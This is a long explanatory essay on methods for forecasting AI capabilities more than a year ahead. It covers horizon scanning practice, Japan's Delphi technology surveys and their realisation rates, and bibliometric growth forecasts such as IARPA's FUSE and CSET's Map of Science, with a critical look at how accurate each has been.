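# Looking more than a year ahead at AI capabilities: methods, limits and use by policymakers

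## What horizon scanning is, and what changes after twelve months

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change, such as a new technology, a risk or a social shift, that could matter to an organisation or a government. The aim is to notice the change while there is still time to prepare. The practice is not limited to AI. Singapore runs a scanning office for strategic risks, Australia and New Zealand have scanned together for new health technologies, and the electronics company Philips has scanned for developments in kitchen equipment. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2019) describes these among 27 cases from a study for the European Commission.

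The Commission's definition of horizon scanning, which Cuhls reproduces, is a "systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments". These signs include weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a development that may or may not become important. The British definition, in the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight*, also specifies that scanning looks "beyond the Parliamentary term", and so past the next election. The same office's handbook, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), recommends looking ten, twenty or more years ahead. A forecast window (how far ahead an exercise looks) of two or three years is short by that standard, but already long for AI.

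### One question in four forms

Scanning is one part of foresight, but people often use the two words interchangeably. Cuhls objects that this misleads the clients who pay for such work, because a scan only provides information, which somebody must still turn into a strategy. Forecasts and scenarios add to the confusion. One question about AI can illustrate how the terms differ: will AI systems be able to carry out, on their own, software projects that take a skilled programmer a month?

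A horizon scanner looks for signs that exist today. These might be a research paper in which AI agents (systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision) keep usable notes for weeks, a start-up that sells finished software instead of programmers' hours, or a fall in job adverts for junior developers. None of these signs establishes what AI will be able to do more than a year from now. The scanner produces a list of things worth watching, with a note on why.

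A forecaster commits to a statement definite enough to check. For instance, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that by 31 December 2029 some AI system on public sale will complete half of a published set of month-long projects without human help (this example is invented). A single forecast of this kind can hardly prove right or wrong, but many forecasts together let anyone test the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Events given a 40% chance should happen about 40% of the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments set in motion at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, cites a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts in that study saw a 50% chance that AI models would reach an accuracy of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level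 problems of a mathematics test named FrontierMath.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, usually without a probability. Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In one, AI systems complete many professional digital tasks that might take a person a month, while people give high-level direction. In another, progress has stalled, and the systems can do tasks that might take a person some hours but still need detailed prompting and review. The OECD treats all four as plausible and does not choose between them. A ministry can use them to stress-test a policy by checking how it would perform in each.

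Foresight is the wider practice of exploring possible futures to improve present decisions. Cuhls defines it as "the systematic debate of complex futures". In such a debate, a labour ministry would discuss the scanner's signs, the forecast and the scenarios with employers, unions and universities, and work out with them what to decide this year about training programmers. GO-Science contrasts foresight with forecasting models, which project past trends on a fixed view of how the system works and so become less reliable as the world changes. This contrast is somewhat too sharp for AI, because many AI forecasters rely on judgement as well as trend lines and can assign a probability to a break in the trend.

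### The scanning cycle

According to Cuhls, European practice divides foresight into four phases: gathering intelligence, making sense of it, selecting priorities and implementing the result. Horizon scanning makes up most of the first phase and part of the second. In practice, scanning involves five steps.

Horizon scanning starts with the scope, which GO-Science tells teams to set by agreeing on a "scoping question". The question fixes the subject, the forecast window and whether the exercise covers a whole topic or contributes to a larger process. A team studying the future of the car will probably miss changes that a team studying mobility would catch. By the same reasoning, a team studying the future of chatbots may overlook AI that operates other software.

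The next step is to collect material. In GO-Science's method, a project starts with no more than ten scanners from varied backgrounds. Each writes about a page a week on one development, covering what it is, how it relates to the policy area and why it might matter, so ten people produce some 60 pages in six weeks. They label each page as political, economic, social, technological, legal or environmental, so that the team can see whether it has read only about technology. A "scan of scans", a digest of what other organisations have already published, is quicker, but GO-Science warns that it will inevitably be out of date, which matters more in AI than in most fields. Another shortcut is a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their views after seeing the group's anonymous answers.

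Filtering then removes nearly everything. In Romania's NOSEit project, one of the cases in Cuhls, 17 master's students worked through 17,000 news items a month on a game-like platform, in rotating pairs of one extractor and one assessor. They kept 2% as weak signals, about 340 items, and picked 30 of those as the month's best, or roughly one in 570 of the original items. Software now does part of this work. To choose ten emerging technologies for 2026, the World Economic Forum and the publisher Frontiers ran an AI-based workflow over more than 1,200 candidates before experts assessed novelty and likely impact, according to Frontiers' *Tech race moves from AI to factories, hospitals, and power grids* (2026). These ratios measure how strict a filter is. Finding out whether it keeps the right items would require checking the rejected ones later.

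Interpretation is harder to reduce to a procedure. GO-Science suggests holding a workshop to score each surviving item from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then including four to eight drivers of change in the written report, some of them improbable but with large potential effects. For AI, however, likelihood is often in dispute. Foresight practitioners call a factor that is both important to the outcome and hard to predict a "critical uncertainty", and they build scenarios around it instead of scoring it. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* describes a method that takes this approach. It starts by scanning for weak signals, using sources such as patent analysis and crowd forecasting, then develops scenarios that show how several risks might interact.

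The last step is handing the results to someone who can act on them, and much of the value is lost there. Cuhls observes that organisations often make too little use of their scans. Fraunhofer ISI's *Models of Horizon Scanning* (2015), the study behind that article, calls for a clear route from scanners to users, a broker to manage it, and a format that fits the users' level of attention. GO-Science prefers involving decision-makers from the start to presenting them with a finished report, because the benefit often comes from avoiding bad ideas and correcting assumptions along the way. It concedes that this effect is hard to prove afterwards. A hand-over can also include triggers, which are observable events, agreed in advance, that prompt a review or an action. For the question about month-long projects, a trigger might be the first time an AI system on sale reliably finishes week-long projects.

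This advice rests mostly on practitioners' experience. The European study drew on 26 interviews with practitioners and 27 cases, chosen partly because they were considered successful for their purpose. It can therefore describe how established programmes operate, but not how often scanning works.

### Official practice since 2020

A larger and more recent collection is the OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), a guide for policymakers that draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025. Fraunhofer ISI, the German research institute where Cuhls works, synthesised 64 openly available technology scans for the guide and contributed to a taxonomy of active scanners, as the institute reports in *Scan of scans*. Practice varies widely, from units inside a single government to international initiatives. The OECD highlights technologies such as advanced materials, quantum technologies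 and bioengineering, which have consequences for security, resilience and sustainability. It also finds that organisations struggle to interpret early signals and that the field needs robust standards. The need for standards makes interpretation harder, because a minister who receives two conflicting scans has no agreed way to judge which is the better piece of work.

Most of the 167 foresight practitioners surveyed for the OECD and World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* already use AI to scan for signals, analyse large datasets and help with scenarios. Many report that it saves them considerable time, but they worry about reliability and bias, and data-security rules limit what public servants may use. According to the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), between 60% and 69% use AI to speed up early research, and at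 that level they regard it as a research assistant incapable of true judgement. If that view of 2025 tools still holds, AI speeds up collecting and filtering signals but does little for interpretation, which the OECD finds is the difficult part.

### Why the line falls at about a year

Horizon scans of AI mainly track foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, which developers train on broad data and people can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, named eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Newer models have since surpassed all eight.

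Observers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Forecasters like benchmarks because a score settles whether a forecast came true. Policymakers have more reason for caution because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. Test questions also sometimes turn up in the training data.

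Roughly twelve months is a useful dividing line because of how companies make frontier models. Developers first gather and clean data, then pre-train the model on it so that the model learns general patterns. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model for particular uses, which is called post-training, combine it with tools and filters, test the whole system and release it. Much of what will reach the public within a year is therefore already being built, trained or tested, so a forecast over that period is largely about systems that already exist in some form.

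Beyond a year, the methods, spending and regulation that shape AI development can all change. Bengio and colleagues explain that for about a decade, most advances came from larger training runs. Developers then obtained further large gains by letting models compute for longer when they answer and write out intermediate steps. A forecaster who had followed only the size of training runs would have missed this second source of progress. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A frontier run costs around $500 million in computing alone, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion, but companies may cut that spending sharply if revenue disappoints. The Biden administration addressed foundation models in a 2023 executive order, which was no longer in force by the time Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025.

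A longer window also magnifies mistakes about the rate of growth. If an analyst slightly underestimates how fast a capability grows, the forecast will be slightly too low after one year. The forecast for the second year then applies the same low rate to a figure that is already too low, so the error compounds with each further year. One measure that grows in this compounding way is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Bengio and colleagues put its doubling time at about seven months for software tasks, but that figure is now out of date.

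Twelve months is still a rule of thumb, and it can be too short or too long. Some trends can be foreseen further ahead. According to the same report, computing power per frontier model could keep growing at recent rates until around 2030 without hitting fundamental limits in chips or energy. Adoption can also be slow. Medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely.

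Surprises also happen well within a year. People who know that a model is in training still do not know what it will be able to do, and outsiders often do not know that it is in training, because companies disclose little about the systems they use internally. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform, including mathematics problems that require novel insight, but AI systems were proving famous open conjectures before the end of that year.

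### The evidence dilemma

Most of this uncertainty would resolve with time, but waiting carries risks. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. If governments act early, they may entrench rules that do not work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

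Bommasani and colleagues respond by counting prediction, modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of comparable technologies as evidence, alongside observed harms. They also argue for moving early because the first design choices for a technology tend to persist, as they did with the internet, which makes late correction harder. The argument is sound but incomplete, because bad rules can persist as well as good ones, and the other side of the dilemma is the risk of entrenching mistakes.

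A more useful part of Bommasani and colleagues' proposal is policy that generates evidence. Requirements to disclose safety practices, or to report harmful incidents after a model's release, give regulators information they would otherwise lack, and are less burdensome than a ban if the feared danger never appears. Bommasani and colleagues also want any law that sets a numerical threshold to include a procedure for changing the threshold or replacing the measure behind it. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations but call contingency planning across several scenarios essential. A government can take either approach without knowing which future will arrive, but it must still judge how much to trust a given prediction, and for that it needs to know how earlier predictions turned out.

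## Japan's expert surveys since 1971 and the accuracy of old technology forecasts

Japan has the longest record of technology forecasts that can be checked. About every five years since 1971, its government has asked scientists and engineers which technologies will arrive over the following thirty years, and it has gone back several times to check which ones did. Researchers elsewhere have scored other old forecasts in a similar way. Most of the results are less encouraging than they look because of how the judges awarded points.

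### How a Delphi survey works

The Japanese surveys use the Delphi method. A history of foresight by the Japanese think tank CIGS (2024) traces it to the 1950s at RAND, an American research organisation that worked mainly for the military. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the method there to get a group's combined judgement without the pressures of a meeting, where a senior or stubborn member can sway everyone else. In an early experiment they asked experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount.

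The organisers of a Delphi survey write a list of topics, each a short statement of a possible development. They send the list to experts, who answer separately and anonymously, for instance with the year in which they expect each development. The organisers then work out the median (the middle answer when all are in order) and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. They send this summary back with the same questions, and each expert may keep or change their first answer. Some Delphi surveys also circulate written reasons and run for several rounds, but the Japanese ones stop after two rounds.

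Suppose seven experts estimate when software will interpret between doctors and foreign patients well enough for hospitals to rely on it. The question and the figures are invented.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2032 | 2029–2040 |
| Round 2 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 | 2032 | 2034 | 2036 | 2040 | 2032 | 2031–2036 |

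The median stays at 2032, but the range covering the middle half of forecasts narrows from eleven years to five. Nobody has built or tested anything in the meantime. The narrower range is more trustworthy only if the experts who changed their forecasts did so because they thought the others knew something they didn't, not because they disliked being outliers. Expert A, who may have seen a working prototype, has kept the same forecast, but the published median does not reflect it.

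Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found this kind of convergence in Japan's tenth survey. In the second round, the spread of answers narrowed for about half of the topics, and the forecast dates for about a fifth were two or three years later than in the first round.

Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes a question from the sixth survey about cloning livestock from body cells. The experts' median forecast was 2015. They had answered just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997. Yokoo concludes that the method can lose the views of a far-sighted minority and is poorly suited to predicting breakthroughs.

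A median date also means less than it appears to. The first survey, in 1971, gave a median date of 2000 for cloning laboratory animals from body cells, which looks remarkably accurate. But *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾, 2010), the Japanese original of Yokoo's article, advises reading that date only as a sign that about half of the experts thought cloning possible in the long run.

### From questionnaire to science plan

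The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, has run the surveys since the fifth, in 1992. The first survey had 644 topics and 2,482 responses, and the fifth had 1,149 topics. For the eleventh, 74 experts in seven panels drew up 702 topics, according to NISTEP's summary of the results for computing and services, *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019). Across all fields, 6,697 people answered the first round and 5,352 answered the second. The twelfth and latest survey went out in the summer of 2024 and covered the period to 2055, with about 836 topics in eight fields, according to NISTEP's call for participants, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024).

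The questionnaire covers more than dates. In 2019 respondents rated each topic's importance to Japan and the country's competitiveness in it. They then estimated when it would be technically realised anywhere in the world and when it would be in practical use in Japan. NISTEP set a low bar for technical realisation, counting a technology as realised once a laboratory could see how to develop it. Respondents also chose policy measures from a list. For three of the AI topics, 79% chose training and securing skilled people as a step towards technical realisation. A ministry can act on that answer even if the forecast date turns out to be wrong.

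The share of respondents from companies and other employers outside academia and public research fell from 38% in the ninth survey to 15% in the eleventh, in 2019. Even in computing, 69% of the 2019 respondents worked at universities and similar institutions. Companies build the frontier AI models, so the panel probably had too few of the people best placed to see what was coming.

The results feed into Japan's basic plans for science and technology, which the government has issued for five-year periods since 1996. NISTEP designed the eighth survey as source material for the next plan and ran it in direct contact with the council and ministry departments discussing that plan. The twelfth survey serves the plan for 2026 to 2030. In the overview *第12回科学技術予測調査*, NISTEP researcher 黒木 (2025) names funding agencies, think tanks and industry as further intended users. Other ministries also use the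 surveys. For example, slides from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *（参考）今後のテクノロジーの進展の見通し* (総務省, 2026), cite the twelfth survey's final report as their source on coming technologies. Planners therefore receive the results, but this is not evidence that they would have chosen differently without them.

The Delphi questionnaire is now one part of a larger exercise. According to the same overview, the twelfth survey began with horizon scanning, followed by workshops on desirable futures, the Delphi rounds and scenarios. For the scanning, NISTEP asked its network of experts three times between 2020 and 2023 to name technologies worth watching, and collected more than 2,300 answers. The second and third times, it asked separately for ideas that might not be feasible but would change a great deal if they worked. Staff then plotted the answers on a map of 73,276 research grants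 and found that specialists from well outside computer science were naming AI. Planners can use such a map to notice a field without anyone having to forecast a date.

### What the 70% figure counts

During the ninth survey, in 2009, twelve expert panels reviewed the topics from the first five surveys and decided by consensus whether each had been fully, partly or not realised. Yokoo reports that around 70% had been at least partly realised. A topic counted as partly realised if only some of its elements had happened, or if it had happened on one reading but not on another.

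A great deal depends on that middle category. The Institute for Future Technology, a Tokyo research body, separated the three verdicts in 未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011). Its figures show how each survey stood roughly twenty years on:

| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
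| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fifth survey's accuracy is 68% if partial successes count and 10% if they do not. The fall in full successes in the first column does not prove that experts became worse at forecasting, because the questions became harder. Topics that respondents expected soon made up 24% of the first survey and less than 2% of the fifth. Later surveys also had more questions about whether a technology would spread through society, which judges find difficult to answer with a plain yes or no. The total appears stable because partial successes replaced most of the lost full successes, so it does not prove lasting skill either.

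Accuracy varied by field, and the ranking depends on whether partial realisation counts as success. Forecasts about environment, safety, health and life science did well when it counted, while those about information and communications technology did well on full realisation. Transport and energy forecasts did badly. Technical problems explain most failures, although cost was often an obstacle for energy and infrastructure. In communications, about 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys failed because something else met the same need. For example, experts in 1992 expected a worldwide network of ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004.

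The 70% and 10% figures don't measure whether the dates were right. The panels did not compare predicted with actual years, because it is often hard to say when a technology arrived. For some topics, the expected date kept moving later. In 1977 experts expected techniques to stop cancer spreading through the body by 1993. The date moved to around 2000 in the 1982 survey, 2002 or 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 or 2011 in the 1992 survey. In the ninth survey, experts expected a drug in 2023 and its general use in 2032.

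The panels listed thirteen developments from the fifth survey that seemed to have arrived more than five years ahead of the forecast, nine of them in life science and medicine, but all thirteen were only partly realised. One was AI that imitates the brain's thought process, which experts had expected in 2017 and the panels judged partly realised by the end of 2009. Another was an explanation of how thought relates to the activity of neurons. It is hard to see what evidence could have counted against such loosely worded topics.

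NISTEP later commissioned another check from the Institute for Future Technology (未来工学研究所), published as *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023). The institute assessed 1,596 topics, mostly from the 1997 and 2001 surveys, with some left unrealised from 1992. Staff first looked for press releases and news reports, then put unclear cases to NISTEP's expert network, and finally held panel meetings and interviews. This is better than relying on consensus alone because it requires someone to look for evidence. The share of topics fully or partly realised was again about 70%.

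### Computing and AI topics

The early surveys contain some impressive ideas about computing. In 1971 experts foresaw a worldwide real-time system for booking transport and hotels, and in 1992 an electronic library where people could search for and watch films. Yokoo counts such network services among the successes, though the experts did not use the word "internet". However, the panels could credit the booking forecast whether the system arrived in 1980, as predicted, or much later.

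Conversely, some forecasts that were judged failures look more accurate now, so the assessment of an old forecast depends on when it is made. In 1977 experts expected that by 1996 people would program computers by voice, and the 2009 panels marked the topic unrealised for lack of need. In 2026 many people describe a program in ordinary language, typed or spoken, and an AI system writes it.

The choice of topics is more revealing than the scores. Two NISTEP researchers, 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the survey database for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and found 122 topics. There were 13 in 1987 and 14 in 1992, then 10, 5 and 1, and none in 2010, just before deep learning, the technique behind today's models, began its rapid advance around 2012. The count rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in the latest survey. The number of AI topics thus followed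 the field's booms, though the search may have missed related topics that used other words.

The 2019 survey allows a comparison of dates, because it asked about several things that have since happened. The years are medians.

| Topic in 2019 | Technically possible | In use in Japan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with people that feels natural | 2028 | 2030 | Publicly available since late 2022 |
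| Convincing text, images and sound on request | 2027 | 2029 | Text and images since 2022, with music and speech soon after |
| Software that writes, debugs and tests programs | 2029 | 2032 | In routine use |
| Robots running unstaffed factories, shops, warehouses and deliveries | 2026 | 2029 | Still exceptional |
| A theory of why deep learning works | 2028 | 2030 | Still incomplete |

The experts expected natural conversation with a machine to be nine years away, and their date was about six years too late. This is hardly in dispute, since 岸本 and 富澤 themselves describe talking to ChatGPT as natural enough to feel like talking to a person. The experts also got the order wrong, expecting unstaffed factories and shops to become technically possible two years before natural conversation. A government that relied on this order would have prepared for robots in warehouses before chatbots in offices.

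The dates also bunch together. For 84 of the 107 computing topics, the median forecast for technical realisation fell between 2026 and 2030, or seven to eleven years ahead. Such a narrow range for topics as different as secretarial software and film translation suggests that many respondents used "about ten years" to mean "not soon, but foreseeable", though some of the dates may reflect careful judgement.

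A statement that combines several claims can be judged partly realised. The programming topic, for example, also required that people be able to find and download the world's open-source software modules in one place. A judge could call the whole topic realised because the difficult part has happened, or partly realised because of the requirement about modules.

The AI topics in the latest survey are bolder. They include general-purpose AI that outperforms experts, which respondents rated 79 out of 100 for importance, AI that forms and tests hypotheses (72), and measures to prepare for AI that surpasses humans (78). Respondents gave higher scores to preventing disinformation (85) and to using AI to create jobs and halve working hours (86). NISTEP published these results in May 2025, and the AI proofs of open conjectures came within about eighteen months, in 2026, so AI that forms and tests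 hypotheses, the lowest-rated of the three bold topics, was soon partly under way. Across all fields, according to 小岩井 (2026), the five most important topics were battery recycling, urban flood control, warnings of river-dyke failure, protection against intrusion into control systems and devices, and weather forecasting. A thirty-year survey of all science may be right to put these first, but a minister could not have learned from it that AI was the field moving fastest.

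### Other scored forecasts

Computing forecasts were also unusually accurate in the best-known American check. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that judges rated fewer than half of these forecasts both good and timely. The share was about 80% in computers and communications and less than half in the other fields. Albright attributes the difference to the cost of computing and communication, which fell exponentially for decades and so allowed innovations that depended on cheaper components to arrive as forecast.

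If that explanation is right, the advantage should be limited to products that engineers already know how to build once the parts are cheap enough. In 2019 few experts knew that natural conversation would come largely from training bigger models on more text, so even with a correct forecast of chip prices they could not have predicted when it would arrive.

Albright could say little about method, because all hundred forecasts came from one book. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) collected forecasts from many sources and tested nine attributes that might explain accuracy. Only the method and the length of the forecast window had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, such as extending a trend, and when they covered shorter windows.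 But forecasts that drew on experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues infer that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Forecast dates were too early about as often as they were too late, so adding a few years to every date would not have helped.

Most of the topics in Japan's surveys came about in some form, but the forecast dates drifted or bunched together. The date is usually what matters to a policymaker with a decision due in three years.

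Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) were more favourable about long windows in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, which assessed forecasts that several authors had made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. This does not contradict the effect of window length that Fye and colleagues found, because the set had no short-range forecasts for comparison. Military equipment also takes decades to develop and stays in service for decades more, so a well-informed author in the 1990s could already see much of what armies would have in 2020. Forecasters of frontier AI do not have this advantage, because developers replace their models within months.

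### Muehlhauser's objections

Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined this literature for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy had also commissioned Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, to study long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser concluded that past exercises teach us little, mainly because of how people recorded and scored them. Many forecasts are too imprecise to judge. Few include a probability, and they are rarely compared with a baseline, a simple rival method whose score would show how difficult the questions were.

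The criticism about vague wording plainly applies to Japan's surveys, as the topic on brain-like AI shows. Vague wording also affects the American work, where Fye and colleagues had to interpret many forecasts, especially those from government documents, before they could score them. It does most damage when the judges are lenient. In 2009 the judges were panels that NISTEP had convened for its next survey, and the institute that carried out the later check had worked with NISTEP on the eighth survey. There is no sign of bad faith in either case, but neither group had a reason to be strict, and both could always choose "partly realised" as a rating.

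Selection is a more serious difficulty, because judges can score only the topics on the list, and omitting a development does not lower the forecasters' score. The 2010 survey left out AI, for example, but this will never reduce its realisation rate. Scores for Kahn and Wiener's list also ignore omissions, and the military forecasts come from authors who had chosen to publish on the subject. This weakness matters for horizon scanning, where an omission can do more harm than a wrong date.

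The main weakness of the 70% figure is that it lacks a baseline. A forecaster with no technical knowledge who answered "yes, in some form" to every topic on the five Japanese lists would also score 70%. The figure measures how plausible the panels' topics were. It does not measure the skill of the thousands of experts who then supplied the dates.

Topics that the experts expected early did come true more often than those they expected late, a difference that a forecaster who said yes to everything could not have predicted. Early topics had more time to arrive after their due date, so the comparison overstates the experts' skill, but they could evidently tell easier problems from harder ones. The finding that computing forecasts did well has stronger support, since it appears under full realisation in Japan, in Albright's judgements and in the sample of Fye and colleagues. Neither result makes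 a single date for an AI capability reliable, as the 2019 answers on conversation show. None of this evidence can be used to test calibration, because a median year is not a probability. Surveys of machine-learning researchers have collected probabilities on a large scale since 2016, which makes that test possible.

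## Reading papers, demos and products for early signs

Programs that monitor research count whatever researchers publish, so they are less likely than a survey to leave out a whole field, as Japan's survey did with AI in 2010. They can also detect activity years before a product exists, but they are much worse at showing which activity will matter.

### How programs monitor research

Researchers who work on the same problem tend to cite one another. An algorithm can use these citations to sort tens of millions of papers into clusters that roughly match research topics, without anyone naming the topics first. Analysts then track each cluster's share of the world's publications.

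Other programs look for bursts of new terms. They extract phrases from titles and abstracts and flag those that are new, appear in more papers each year and spread from one research group to others. *An indicator of technical emergence* describes a script that computes scores from these criteria for any chosen subject. A new phrase can appear before a subject has enough papers to form a cluster, but researchers also give new names to old ideas, and counting words isn't enough to distinguish these from new ideas.

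A link prediction program builds a network of concepts, connecting two concepts if a paper mentions both. It then estimates which unconnected concepts researchers will combine next.

All of this assumes that emerging technologies leave discernible traces in scientific papers and patents. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, called this a fundamental hypothesis of its FUSE programme.

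### Forecasting which topics will grow

IARPA launched FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition) in September 2011 (ODNI, *IARPA Launches New Program*, 2011) and ran it until 2017. The agency wanted a system that would read papers and patents in English and Chinese, across all disciplines, and nominate emerging topics with evidence that an analyst could check. The forecast window was two to five years.

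The main difficulty was deciding what would count as success. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), co-written by the programme's founding manager, describes several attempts. The teams compared the system's rankings with expert opinion, and later with how often researchers went on to use a term. Small numbers distorted the growth rates, since a topic that goes from two papers to six has tripled. Information from after the forecast date also leaked into the training data.

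After consulting potential users, the programme borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. Meteorologists who predict a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that occur. Suppose there are 100 storms and 150 warnings, of which 50 are correct. That leaves 100 false alarms and 50 missed storms. The critical success index divides the hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses:

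50 / (50 + 100 + 50) = 25%

This became the pass mark for forecasting research growth three years ahead. It is easy to explain to an official, but it is unrelated to how many false alarms an agency can investigate.

Klavans and colleagues tested their own method against that mark. Their older model sorted 38.7 million papers into about 92,000 clusters. They called growth exceptional if a cluster's share of world publications rose by more than 8% a year over three years, measured from its earlier peak. They scored each cluster on four indicators. The age of its papers carried the most weight, followed by how recently its share had peaked. The other two were the number of papers in leading journals and whether authors had begun to cite newer work.

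In computing, 172 of 3,261 clusters grew exceptionally after 2014. The method flagged about 258 and was right about 111 of them, which gives a critical success index of about 35%. Flagging clusters at random would have been right about 5% of the time, so the method did much better than chance. But the test was generous. Klavans and colleagues set the number of flags at one and a half times the number of clusters that did grow, which a forecaster cannot know in advance, and they chose the method's weights partly from the same outcomes they used to score it. They also left out clusters with fewer than 20 papers a year, where a horizon scanner would hope to find weak signals. With those included, neither of their two models reached an index of 25% in any year.

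The method can be right about most of the topics it names and still miss the development that matters most to a government. Of the ten highest-scoring computing clusters in 2014, eight grew as forecast, including the internet of things and software-defined networks. None of the ten was about neural networks, although deep learning had already transformed image recognition. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, ranked first in the AI top ten for 2018. That list had no cluster for the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in June 2017 and that is now used in nearly all language models.

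Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adopted the method for policy work. In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) merged four databases, one of them Chinese, and sorted 104.9 million papers into about 127,000 clusters. They classed 600 clusters as AI and forecast extreme growth for 161 of these between May 2020 and May 2023. The 161 included clusters on text completion and conversation models, which seems far-sighted because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But the list also included soft robotics, hate-speech detection and GANs, and it was too long to help officials much in narrowing their priorities.

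In tests on three earlier periods, the critical success index averaged 17% for all clusters and 19% for AI clusters, both below the FUSE pass mark. The AI figure ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the clustering algorithm is partly random and drew the AI clusters differently each time.

The method did worse in regular use. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) built it into a public website, and only about 10% of the clusters it flagged went on to extreme growth, according to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*. In ETO's newer data, under 9% of all clusters had extreme growth. If the true share was close to 9%, the flags were hardly better than random picks.

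ETO has replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster. The team tested it on a fifth of the clusters, held back from training, but these covered the same years as the training data, 2015 to 2022. The test therefore shows that the network can handle unfamiliar topics, but not unfamiliar years. Forecasts from data up to the end of 2025 cover 2026 to 2028, so they can't be fully checked until 2029.

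New topics take even longer to appear. ETO last redrew the clusters in 2025, according to its *Documentation*, and until the next redraw it assigns each new paper to the existing cluster that the paper cites most. Papers on a subject that began in 2026 will therefore be scattered among older clusters.

CSET has also proposed a more modest use for the map, which *Key Takeaways From “Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends”* describes in a trial with research from the US Department of Defense. Analysts start from papers that matter to one organisation, find the clusters that contain them and look for unusual activity nearby. A department can use this to see what is happening now in fields it already cares about, even if the growth forecasts fail.

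### Predicting new combinations of ideas

In the Science4Cast contest, held from August to November 2021, entrants had to predict which concepts AI researchers would study together for the first time. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, took 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 papers and connected every two that appeared together, producing a network of almost 18 million links. Each method used the network as it stood in an earlier year to rank 10 million unconnected pairs by how likely researchers were to combine them within one, three or five years.

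Krenn and colleagues compared ten methods, several of them contest entries. The best scored up to 93% on AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair that researchers later combined above a randomly chosen pair that they did not. Guessing gives 50%. For pairs that researchers went on to combine in at least three papers, the best score was above 99%.

These scores overstate how useful the predictions are, because only about 1% to 3% of the pairs became connected. Suppose 2% did, or 200,000 of the 10 million pairs. A method with an AUC of about 93% might find half of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would produce 100,000 correct predictions and 196,000 false ones, so about one in three would be right.

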